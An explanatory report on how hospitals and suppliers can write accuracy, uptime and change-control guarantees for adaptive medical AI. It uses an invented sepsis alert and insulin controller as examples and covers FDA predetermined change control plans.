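# Service-level and safety guarantees for adaptive medical AI systems

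## What adaptive medical AI is and what a guarantee covers

An adaptive medical AI system is clinical software whose output for the same input can change after a hospital has installed it. The change may come from retraining on new records, tuning to one patient, or the supplier replacing the model. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until someone deliberately releases a new version. Both kinds come with promises to the hospital, usually written as service levels. A service level sets a target for a measured property of the service, a measuring period, and a consequence for missing the target. A familiar example is uptime, the share of hours in which the software runs. Clinical accuracy is harder to promise because the figure the hospital relied on when buying the software came from one version of the model and one group of patients, and both can change.

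This report uses two invented systems as examples throughout. The first is an alert for sepsis, which is organ damage that occurs when the body responds badly to an infection, and which needs early treatment. The alert scores 4,000 admissions a month, of which 5% have sepsis, and its supplier retrains it on new records. The second is an insulin controller worn by one person with type 1 diabetes. It reads a glucose sensor, sets the insulin dose every few minutes, and gradually adjusts its settings to how that person responds.

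### Locked and adaptive systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that counts as a device. Its glossary of digital health terms, which has no legal force, describes a locked model as one that "does not change with use". The FDA describes an adaptive model there as one that has a defined learning process and may give different outputs for the same inputs before and after a change.

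Most AI devices on the market are locked. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general practice once a regulator has authorised a device, with any later modification going through controlled validation. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices reached 1,614 entries in its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor's site. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (The Medical Futurist, 2026) gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The total covers AI devices in general, not just adaptive ones, and the FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. The list also leaves out software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that US law exempts administrative software, as well as some tools that support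 clinicians' decisions if the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A hospital may therefore run clinical AI, locked or adaptive, that no device regulator has examined.

Regulation explains much of the preference for locking. The FDA evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. In the European Union, an update may count as a significant change and trigger a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the paperwork and cost often lead makers to sell a static model. China goes further, with 2022 guidelines that require developers to lock self-learning algorithms after marketing and prohibit automatic updates unless the regulator approves the modification, as summarised in *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues,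 2025).

Whether a product is locked also depends on the period considered, and the period that matters to a buyer is the contract term. If the supplier of the sepsis alert retrains it every quarter, the model is locked for three months at a time but adaptive over a three-year contract.

### Four ways a system changes

In scheduled retraining, the supplier fits the model again at intervals on more or newer records and releases the result as a new version. Afdideh and colleagues did this with a research model for sepsis, which they built on public hospital data to demonstrate their software for governing updates. They retrained it five times on records from a single hospital, doubling the training set from 8,134 to 16,268 samples, and tested every version on the same 4,067 patients. The model detected 72.3% of sepsis cases at the start and between 74.2% and 75.3% after each retraining. This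 small improvement came with no change in the patient population, so a supplier cannot expect an exact accuracy figure to stay the same from one release to the next. The advantage of scheduled retraining is that each new version can be tested before it is used on patients.

Tuning to one patient happens inside the device. Medtronic says its insulin pump software, SmartGuard, uses "adaptive control" to adjust delivery every five minutes, in a description the FDA (2026) published with clearance letter K253701. The invented controller is adaptive because it revises its estimate of how far a unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose. The same reading, with everything else equal, can therefore lead to different doses in March and May. A changing dose alone doesn't make a controller adaptive, since a locked formula also gives different doses for different glucose readings. Because each wearer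 soon has a different version of the controller, its maker cannot test every version before use, but it can test the rule for tuning and the limits on how far tuning may go.

In continuous learning from use, the model updates itself as cases come in, without a separate release. Freyer and colleagues give the example of diagnostic models that keep learning from new data. They point out that a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker lists future changes for the regulator to authorise along with the device, covers only changes the maker can anticipate, which excludes open-ended learning. Because of this limit and the practice of locking, a buyer is unlikely to find continuous learning in an authorised device today. A supplier who advertises a product that learns from every patient may well mean scheduled retraining, so it is worth asking how the product is updated.

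The remaining kind of change starts outside the device maker's firm. Some newer products rest on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company may have trained, and when that company replaces its model, the product changes too. The FDA addressed this in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted in its account of the paper that the model developer, rather than the device manufacturer, may initiate such a change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists effects beyond accuracy, including refusal behaviour, content policies and output formatting, that third-party models may have. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the performance of generative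 devices may drift even without a discrete modification, which is awkward for quality rules that rely on a design change to trigger new checks.

Few authorised products raise this problem yet. The Medical Futurist found no authorised device using generative AI as of September 2026, though MedTech Dive wrote only that most authorised devices do not use it. The nearest commercial example is a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA gave it a breakthrough designation in March 2026, which can speed a review but is not permission to sell. A buyer of any such product needs to find out whether an outside company controls the underlying model and what notice that company gives before replacing it.

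### The accuracy measures, on the sepsis alert

Suppose that the invented alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. One month of 4,000 admissions then looks like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 380 | 540 |
| No alert | 40 | 3,420 | 3,460 |
| Total | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 160 of 200. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 3,420 of 3,800. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 160 of 540, or about 30%. Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. In the FDA's example, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted 20% probability of breast cancer should turn out to have it.

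Nurses and doctors on the ward experience the positive predictive value most directly, since seven in ten alerts are false. It also depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the share of admissions with sepsis fell from 5% to 3%, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the alert would catch 96 cases and raise 388 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 20%. A supplier who had promised 25% would miss the target even though the model had not changed.

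Retraining can also improve one measure while worsening another. When Afdideh and colleagues retrained their sepsis model with a batch of data from another site, sensitivity on the fixed test patients rose from 75.3% to 80.9%, while specificity fell from 92.9% to 88.1%. At the invented hospital, the same changes would mean about 11 more cases caught and about 180 more false alarms each month. Clinicians would have to judge whether that is better overall, but under a guarantee that covers only sensitivity, the change would count as an improvement.

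### Why a locked model can miss its promise

Drift is a change in the inputs, or in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, that can alter a model's performance even if the model stays the same.

Input drift is the more visible kind. The FDA calls it data drift and lists changes in patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods among its causes. At the invented hospital, a new blood analyser might read lactate slightly higher than the old one. The sepsis model would then receive more high values and raise more alerts, even though sepsis had not become more common. Or the hospital might open a cancer unit, where chemotherapy lowers white-cell counts in a way that was rare in the training records.

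In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs look the same. Suppose the emergency department starts giving antibiotics within an hour of arrival. Patients arrive with the same temperatures and blood pressures as last year, but fewer of them develop sepsis. The model is now less well calibrated because its probabilities are too high.

Comparing this month's inputs with an older set can reveal input drift before outcomes are known. Afdideh and colleagues tested this on real records from two hospitals. With batches of 25 patients, their drift score separated same-hospital from other-hospital data only moderately well. With batches of 500, it flagged every batch from the other hospital at a threshold set in advance and raised no false alarms on batches from the same hospital. The invented sepsis alert would fill a batch of 500 admissions in under four days.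 However, two different hospitals are an easy contrast, and a slow change within one hospital would probably take longer to detect. The score also covers only input drift. Concept drift can be detected only once the hospital knows which patients had sepsis, and Afdideh and colleagues leave it to future work.

Ordinary safety reporting does not capture drift. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and others of 943 adverse-event reports on 823 AI devices, submitted to the FDA's database between 2010 and 2023. A gradual loss of accuracy is not an adverse event that anyone can report, and each missed case looks isolated.

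Freyer and colleagues observe that shifts in patients, clinical practice and measurement gradually erode a static model's accuracy, and that adaptation can compensate for them. This is the main argument for adaptive systems. A buyer who insists on a locked model gets unchanging software, which is easier to test and to describe in a contract, but its performance can still change.

### Authorisation, contract and statistical bound

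Suppliers and buyers use the word "guarantee" loosely for three different assurances.

A regulator's authorisation is permission to sell. Most AI devices in the United States come to market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. SmartGuard was compared chiefly with an earlier clearance of the same technology. Its clearance letter contains no undertaking that the device will reach a given level of performance for a given customer. In the letter, the FDA writes that its centre for medical devices, CDRH, "does not evaluate information related to contract liability warranties", though it reminds the company that labelling must be truthful and not misleading. A supplier who cites FDA clearance when asked about guaranteed accuracy has therefore not answered the question.

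A contractual promise binds the supplier to the customer. The two sides choose the measure, the target and what happens if the supplier misses it, such as a service credit (a deduction from the fees). The promise may include a performance floor, which is the lowest value of a clinical measure that the supplier must meet for specified patients, inputs, equipment and workflow. Contract law does not require the target to rest on good evidence. If the credit is small enough, a supplier can promise 80% sensitivity on a guess and pay the credit if the guess is wrong. The credit returns some of the hospital's money but does not help patients whose sepsis went undetected.

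A statistical bound is a calculation from data. Suppose that the invented alert flagged 160 of 200 sepsis cases last month. The usual approximate 95% interval for its sensitivity is

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.80 ± 0.055,

or roughly 74% to 86%. The method behind such an interval captures the true value about 95 times in 100, provided that its assumptions hold. The cases must be independent of one another and typical of the patients to whom the hospital applies the result. The hospital must have identified correctly who had sepsis. And the model must be the one that produced the data. Drift breaks the assumption about typical patients, and retraining breaks the assumption about the model. For the insulin controller there is a further difficulty: a bound from a trial of several hundred people describes their average, and the person wearing the device has a version that nobody else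 has.

Suppose the supplier retrains the sepsis alert in the seventh month, and in the eighth the hospital finds that it flagged only 140 of 200 cases, a sensitivity of 70%. Any FDA authorisation the alert has may well stand, because the FDA requires no new submission for a change that follows an authorised change control plan. The earlier interval of 74% to 86% described the old version and no longer applies. If the contract sets a floor of 75%, the hospital will think it has a claim. The supplier can reply that the interval around the new figure runs from about 64% to 76%, so the true sensitivity might still be above the floor and the low result due to chance. Who is right depends on whether the floor applies to the sensitivity measured in a given month or to the true sensitivity, and the parties have to put that in writing before a result falls below the floor.

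## Choosing what to promise

The supplier of the sepsis alert could have promised something other than sensitivity, and most of the alternatives would have been easier to keep. The table lists nine possible promises, using the alert as the example.

| Service level | Who mainly controls it | When the hospital can know the result |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Supplier, and the hospital's own network | Same day |
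| Response time | Supplier, and the hospital's data feeds | Same day |
| Share of eligible patients scored | Both: the supplier's software and the hospital's tests and records | Within days |
| Sensitivity | Supplier sets the model, hospital usually sets the alert threshold | Weeks later, once reviewers have settled who had sepsis |
| Calibration | Supplier | Weeks to months later, for the same reason |
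| Alerts per clinician | Mostly the hospital, through thresholds and muting | Same day |
| Floors for patient subgroups | Supplier and hospital, as for sensitivity | Months later, or years for a small group |
| Notice of changes | Supplier, or the company behind the underlying model | At each change |
| Time to rollback | Supplier | At a drill or a real fault |

A supplier can meet every one of these on paper while care gets worse.

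### Uptime and response time

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 99.9% uptime allows 43.2 minutes of outage. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, gives the same figure for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, where customers get no credit until downtime exceeds it.

An uptime percentage depends on which hours count. An example in Philips's service terms (2026) counts only 8 am to 5 pm on weekdays, or 2,340 of the year's 8,760 hours, so 60 hours of downtime give an uptime of 97.4%. A sepsis alert could be down every night and weekend without missing a target measured that way, so a hospital needs to agree a longer window for any system that monitors inpatients. Intelerad's *Service Levels Schedule* (2024), for radiology software, excludes maintenance windows, scheduled downtime and emergency updates from the uptime calculation. Excluding updates matters more for an adaptive system because it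 is updated more often. Under the same schedule, unscheduled downtime ends when Intelerad itself records that the software has resumed.

Software can also be running but too slow to help. Microsoft (2025) excludes slowness without an outage from its general service terms, unless a particular service has its own performance target. Average response time is a poor measure because it can hide a few very long waits. *AI Sessions for Network-Exposed AI-as-a-Service* (2026), a proposal from outside medicine, instead sets limits at the 95th and 99th percentiles, a hard timeout, and a minimum share of requests completed. Without that minimum, a supplier could improve its percentiles by dropping slow requests.

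The value of a response-time promise also depends on when timing starts. If a lactate result takes 40 minutes to reach the sepsis alert, a two-second response makes little difference to the patient. The hospital controls much of that delay, so the supplier will probably refuse to promise the whole interval, but the hospital should still measure it.

### Coverage and sensitivity

Suppose the invented alert fails to score 6% of admissions for reasons unrelated to sepsis, such as a broken data feed. Of the 200 patients with sepsis each month, 12 get no score. The alert flags 80% of the other 188, or about 150, which is 75% of all 200. A supplier who counts only scored patients will still report 80%.

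In practice, gaps in coverage may well be related to the illness. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used American records system, using 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The developer advises against using first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who had already met the sepsis criteria by then. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The researchers set the alert threshold to give 60% sensitivity among the remaining patients. At the University of Michigan, where 30.1% of cases were excluded, sensitivity over all sepsis cases would be about 42% if none of the excluded patients had a useful alert. Some of them were perhaps too ill on arrival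 for any prediction to help. Even so, a guarantee of minimum sensitivity needs either a guarantee of minimum coverage or a denominator that includes every eligible patient.

A supplier or hospital can also raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold, which causes more false alarms, or by counting alerts that arrive after a doctor has begun to act. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that hospitals must separately assess performance before clinicians recognise sepsis, for each model and time window. Evidence on the Epic model, measured by AUROC, supports this. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. In *Performance of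 a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a version trained at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Cutting off scores at the first lactate order reduced its AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

### Calibration

Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration. *Before the Clinic* (2025) defines it as the weighted average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies across bands of predicted risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which is not about medicine, describes a four-part contract for this error: a limit, such as 0.05; the population for which the limit holds; how often someone checks; and what happens after a breach.

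That is a sensible form for a promise, but the sepsis alert shows that it leaves the definition of the outcome open. Dutta and colleagues measured one model's error over the same months against three official definitions of sepsis. The error was 0.05 under the definition common in research, 0.06 under the one used in public health surveillance and 0.07 under the one used in US hospital quality reporting. With a limit of 0.05, the model would meet the promise only under the research definition. The scores were also not meant as probabilities (a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk), so a supplier of such a model would have to convert them before promising calibration.

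A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If the invented alert gave every admission a risk of 5%, its calibration error would be about zero, but it wouldn't pick out any patients. A guarantee should therefore cover both calibration and sensitivity.

### Alerts per clinician

Staff notice the number of alerts at once, which makes a cap attractive. But the number falls when sepsis becomes rarer, and each alert then means less. Positive predictive value follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (the share of patients with the condition):

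PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, a fall in prevalence from 5% to 2% cuts the positive predictive value from about 30% to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or about 14%. The invented hospital would get 456 alerts a month instead of 540, which is under any cap based on the old figure, even though the share of true alerts would have halved. A supplier should therefore promise a predictive value only for a stated range of prevalence.

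Differences in prevalence don't fully explain why predictive value varies between hospitals. At the same 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 20% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 13% at Michigan, although sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth. MetroHealth's value was higher because specificity was 96% there, compared with 83% at Michigan.

Muting alerts is the quickest way to meet a cap on their number. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated muting on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. Judged hour by hour, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.62. When each alert silenced further alerts for eight hours, it dropped to 0.53, little better than chance. The researchers attribute the drop to early false alarms, which silence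 the alert during the hours when sepsis is developing. Their result comes from one health system and a version of the model without local tuning, but it is a good reason to accept a cap on alerts only with a sensitivity floor measured after muting.

### Floors for patient subgroups

A system can meet an overall minimum while failing a particular group. In the same hospitals, Tuttle and colleagues found a sensitivity of 62% overall, but 35% in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. The system would have met a promised minimum of 60% for all patients combined.

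The model ranked risk more accurately among the younger patients, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.75 for the oldest group. The problem probably comes from the single alert threshold, which few young patients reached, so the hospital might be able to correct part of it without a new model. However, the 35% is uncertain because only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis. Small numbers also give suppliers a reason to offer floors only for large groups, where they are easiest to meet.

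Groups defined by equipment are worth naming, as well as those defined by age, sex and race. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) recommends monitoring by equipment, such as the make of scanner or ECG machine. For the sepsis alert, that would mean separate results for each blood analyser.

### Notice of changes and time to rollback

A supplier has almost complete control over whether it gives notice of changes, unless another company runs the underlying model. But a hospital can receive notice on time and still not know what changed. In Philips' *Schedule 16 AI Manager* (2024), a Canadian contract for a platform that connects hospitals to other companies' AI applications, Philips may change the service as long as it remains "substantially comparable or superior". Without an agreed test, a hospital would struggle to dispute that a changed service meets this standard.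 Microsoft promises 90 days' notice of adverse material changes to its service level agreement, which is different from notice of a new model. Dawson points out in *Your Cloud AI SLA Tells You Less Than You Think* that a customer who calls a model by a general name instead of a pinned version gets whichever version the provider currently runs. Useful notice gives the version, the date, the reason for the change and the test results, early enough for the hospital to run its own test.

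Rollback means returning to an earlier approved version of the model or of its learned settings. A supplier can make its rollbacks look fast by starting the clock only when it accepts that there is a fault. The invented hospital admits about 133 patients a day, six or seven of them with sepsis, so it would want the clock to run from its own report of the fault until the earlier version is scoring patients again. Promised support times may also not cover a loss of accuracy. For the most severe faults, Philips aims to provide relief within 24 hours in 95% of cases, averaged over six months, but a fault belongs in that class only if it stops or severely impairs use of the system for everyone. An alert that runs normally but misses more sepsis would not obviously qualify. Even a fast rollback doesn't guarantee a good result, because drift may have weakened the earlier version too.

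### Stated conditions

The supplier can't answer for every use of its software, so a promise must state the patients, inputs, equipment and workflow for which it holds. The parties also have to agree on how to count cases and score predictions, because two valid methods can give very different figures. Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 sepsis cases among 198,494 encounters under the research definition and only 2,366 under the quality-reporting one. Tuttle and colleagues got a positive predictive value of 14.5% when they took the highest relevant score for each hospital stay, and about 4% when they judged the predictions hour by hour. Those values correspond to about 6 and 24 false alerts for each true one.

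A guarantee can exclude too many patients if its conditions are too narrow. Suppose the sepsis supplier guarantees 85% sensitivity, but only for adults who came through the emergency department and had a full set of blood results within an hour. If 60% of the hospital's sepsis cases meet those conditions, the supplier has guaranteed the detection of only 51% of all cases (0.85 × 0.60). Requiring the patient mix to match the original validation data is worse, because the guarantee ends as soon as the mix drifts. Exclusions borrowed from ordinary software contracts also need care. Microsoft's general terms exclude problems caused by faulty input, which is reasonable for a cloud service, but late and missing values are routine on a ward. A hospital can protect itself by asking what share of last year's patients would have met the conditions and by writing a minimum share into the guarantee.

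### Absolute, relative and process promises

An absolute floor is a fixed minimum level of performance, such as 75% sensitivity. Clinicians can judge whether it is good enough, and it applies whatever causes performance to decline. That makes the supplier responsible for declines it didn't cause, so a cautious supplier will set the floor low or attach conditions to it.

A relative floor limits the loss against a fixed reference, for example to no more than three percentage points below the version the hospital first installed. In the disputed month, the retrained alert flagged 140 of 200 sepsis cases, or 70%. If the hospital runs the original version on the same 200 patients and it flags 144, retraining accounts for two points of the drop from the original 80%, and the patients, the data or chance account for the other eight. The supplier has then kept the relative promise but missed an absolute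 floor of 75%. If the original version flags 160, retraining accounts for the whole drop. Much of the chance variation cancels out in this comparison because both versions score the same patients.

The relative promise sets no minimum performance, so it still holds if drift lowers both versions to 50%. The reference must also stay fixed. If each quarterly release may lose two points against the one before, the alert can lose eight points in a year without a breach.

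A process promise covers only what the supplier does, such as testing every release on local records and reporting results each month. The supplier can keep this promise in full even as the system's alerts miss more patients. It may still be the only promise the supplier offers. The *Essential Checklist* from Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises health care institutions, reports that most AI vendors explicitly disclaim warranties about the accuracy of outputs, and recommends specific performance metrics instead of broad guarantees.

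For a retrained system, it is probably best to combine a relative floor with an absolute one. The relative floor makes the supplier answerable for its own releases, and the absolute floor sets the point at which the hospital stops relying on the system, whoever is at fault. Ardic and Dinc sketch something similar for a tool that assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. Its expected predictive value is 75–85%. A fall below 72% over at least 50 consecutive cases, or over two review cycles, prompts an investigation. A fall below 70% that also differs significantly from the baseline may require recalibration or retraining. They offer these numbers as an illustration, not as tested limits. If the 50 cases were all positive results, a tool with a true value of 80% would fall below 72% by chance in about 6% of batches.

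### Systems tuned to one patient

The maker of the hypothetical insulin controller can't test each wearer's settings in advance, but it can promise limits on every action, such as a maximum amount of insulin in any hour. The device logs each dose, so any breach can be detected, and the maker can promise that none will occur. Such limits don't ensure good treatment, because a controller that delivered no insulin would stay within every maximum while its wearer became dangerously ill.

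The maker can therefore also promise an average outcome across many wearers. Suppose it promises that 1,000 wearers will average 70% of their time with glucose in the target range. It could keep that promise even if 100 of them spent only 45% of their time in range, provided the other 900 averaged about 73%. A second figure, for the share of wearers below 50%, would reveal that group. Both figures should include people who gave up on the device, because the average rises when the worst-served wearers leave.

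The maker can promise each person a warning when their glucose control worsens and a return to the starting settings within a stated time. It can't honestly promise one person a given result, because their glucose also depends on meals, exercise, illness and the condition of the sensor.

### Tools that write text

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. To count its errors, a person must compare the note with what was said, and the total depends on what that person counts. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) reports 46 errors in 2,160 data points from simulated medication histories, or about 2%. If a note held 20 such points and errors fell independently, about a third of notes would contain at least one. Errors also vary in severity, and one of the 46 changed a prawn allergy to no known allergy. A supplier's claim of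 98% accuracy therefore means little until the parties agree on the unit, such as the data point or the note, and on which errors are serious.

A guarantee based on a combined quality score is even easier to meet without improving care. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, largely because the AI notes were more thorough and better organised. The AI notes scored slightly lower on accuracy, 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5. With 18 pairs of notes, the accuracy gap could easily be due to chance, but a supplier could meet a minimum total score with tidier notes that contained more mistakes. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) found omissions in all six products it compared, including three whose notes it rated excellent.

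Graders also disagree. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025) had two experts score each note from 97 visits. Their agreement was high on every criterion in general medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and orthopaedics, but only moderate on 6 of 11 criteria in cardiology and 4 of 11 in paediatrics. A cardiology note near the minimum score might pass with one grader and fail with the other. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) had clinicians audit their own notes. This is cheaper, but a doctor who missed an error when signing a note may miss it again.

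A workable promise for a scribe would be a maximum number of serious errors of each type per 100 notes. Two clinicians independent of the supplier would check a random sample of notes against the recordings. The hospital should also keep a fixed set of recordings and have the notes regenerated and graded whenever the underlying model changes. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) found that notes generated from the same prompt varied between language models, so one model's grades can't be assumed to apply to its replacement.

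## Agreeing in advance which changes are allowed

When a maker significantly changes a medical device in the United States, it normally has to ask the FDA for authorisation again. The supplier of the invented sepsis alert retrains its model every quarter, so it could have to make four submissions a year. An optional predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids most of this work, because the FDA authorises the planned changes, and the tests each must pass, along with the device.

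### Section 515C and the FDA's guidance

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) to the US device statute. The section applies to devices with or without AI and covers both the 510(k) procedure and premarket approval, the stricter review for high-risk devices. Under both, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't justify selling an inadequate first version by promising to improve it later. After the changes, a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device the FDA compared it with.

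The FDA may, but need not, require a plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changed versions. A performance requirement resembles the minimum performance level in a contract, but the FDA, rather than the hospital, enforces it.

Under Section 515C, the maker of a later 510(k) product must also use as its comparator the version of the earlier device that the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a small loss of accuracy in an update could lower the standard for the next product. An updated version can become a comparator only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

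The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued on 18 August 2025. It keeps the three-part structure of the December 2024 edition: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is, because it becomes part of the device's description. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the maker must then carry out the updates exactly as the plan specifies.

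### The description of modifications

The description lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the model over time" would be too vague. Each change should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness.

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for agreement in advance. The first improves measured performance, for example by retraining on new data of the same kind. The second changes the device's inputs or compatibility, such as accepting images from another make of scanner. The third changes how the device is used, for instance by extending it to a subgroup of the original patients for whom the maker previously had too little data. All changes must stay within the device's intended use and, in general, within its indications, which are the conditions and patients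 for which the FDA authorised it.

The supplier of the sepsis alert might list three changes: quarterly retraining, support for a new make of blood analyser, and better scoring of patients on chemotherapy. It could not list prediction of kidney failure, because that would be a new use of the software.

### The modification protocol

The protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The FDA divides it into four parts.

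The data management part covers where new records come from, how the maker establishes which patients had the condition, and how it keeps the test records away from the people who train the model. In the retraining part, the maker states which parts of the model may change, what triggers retraining, and how it will avoid overfitting, where the model learns patterns in its training records that don't hold for other patients. The performance evaluation part contains the study design, the measures, the pass marks and the statistical plan. It should also include checks that nothing else about the device has got worse. The update procedures cover delivery, cybersecurity tests, communication with users, monitoring after release and the criteria for rollback.

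The FDA recommends a table that links every planned change to these methods. A simplified one for the sepsis alert could look like this, with all figures invented:

| Planned change | Data | What may change | Pass mark | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining | New admissions at 12 hospitals; test records from 5 others | The model's weights, with the same inputs | Sensitivity of at least 78% and specificity of at least 89% | All hospitals, after staff approve it |
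| New blood analyser | 2,000 samples run on both old and new analysers | The conversion of results before scoring | Same alert decision for at least 99% of samples | Hospitals with that analyser |
| Patients on chemotherapy | Extra records from cancer units | The model's weights, with the same inputs | Sensitivity of at least 75% in this group, with the retraining pass marks met overall | All hospitals, after staff approve it |

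The pass marks are the part of the plan that matters most to a hospital, but an update can meet them and still perform poorly at one site. The FDA wants test data to come from several sites, generally different from those that supplied the training data, which is a good way to check whether a model works elsewhere. But suppose the retrained alert has a sensitivity of 83%, 82%, 81%, 80% and 69% at five test hospitals with equal numbers of sepsis cases. The average is 79%, so the update passes. The supplier has followed the plan, but the fifth hospital receives a version that misses nearly a third of its sepsis cases. If that hospital's contract requires a sensitivity of at least 75%, the supplier has probably broken it with an update that the FDA's rules allow.

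### The impact assessment

In the impact assessment, the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of unintended bias, and explains how the protocol's tests reduce those risks. The maker must also assess the combined effect of the changes. Retraining might add 40 false alarms a month at the invented hospital, and the chemotherapy change another 40. Nurses might cope with either increase alone, but the two together would raise the monthly total from 380 to 460.

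In a webinar on the 2024 edition, published as the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff said that the assessment should compare each modified version with the unmodified device. After each change, the device should remain as safe and effective as the original. Because the original is a fixed reference, small losses can't add up from one update to the next.

The maker should also consider how a change would affect the rest of the device. If the sepsis software shares a screen with a separate alert for falling blood pressure, more sepsis alerts could make nurses slower to notice the blood pressure alert.

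### When a change falls outside the plan

Before releasing an update, the maker must check that it has followed the protocol's methods, that the update meets the protocol's pass marks, and that the plan lists the change. If so, it records the change in its quality system (the procedures it uses to control design and production) and releases the update. If not, it must assess the change under the ordinary rules, which usually means a new submission.

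The FDA's webinar illustrated this with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during procedures on patients given an imaging drug. The plan let the maker retrain the system to speed up detection, provided that sensitivity and specificity stayed above set levels. A version that processed images 20% faster, with accuracy statistically equivalent to the original, needed no submission. A version for a different dose of the drug needed one because the plan did not include that change.

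Brown and Szewczyk describe other examples from the guidance. The maker of a skin-lesion tool could use its plan to extend the tool to more smartphones if their cameras met a minimum specification, but not to add thermal imaging or offer the tool directly to patients. A plan could also cover retraining patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms, but not a new claim that the software can predict something.

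A change listed in the plan still falls outside it if the change fails its test. If a retrained version of the sepsis alert reaches a sensitivity of 77%, one percentage point below the pass mark, the supplier can keep the existing version in service or, if the protocol allows it, try again. It can't decide afterwards that 77% is good enough, because that would change the plan itself. The FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new submission, though it may accept a special 510(k), a shorter procedure for changes to a maker's own device.

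A maker that releases the failed version departs from its plan. The FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell and can lead to seizure or a court order. These penalties may deter the maker, but they don't compensate the hospital.

An authorised plan permits changes but does not oblige the maker to carry them out. The FDA states that a maker does not depart from its plan by choosing not to make a listed change. The sepsis supplier may therefore never release the chemotherapy improvement listed in its plan. A hospital buying the alert for its cancer unit needs a delivery date for that improvement in the contract.

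### Automatic updates and local versions

The maker must state in the description of modifications whether software will make each change automatically or a person will take part. A change is manual if it involves human input, review or a decision, so retraining that runs by itself but waits for an engineer's approval is still manual. The FDA uses the term "continuous learning" for changes that software makes to the model automatically.

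The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, but it says they add complexity and suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of updates. For the invented insulin controller, a guardrail might let the software raise or lower a setting by at most 5% a week. Six weekly increases of 5% would still raise the setting by 34%, so the maker would also need to limit how far it can move from its starting value.

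An automatic adjustment needs a plan only if it would otherwise require a new submission. If the FDA reviewed the controller's tuning rule and its limits as part of the original device, routine tuning within those limits is probably covered already, but widening them would not be.

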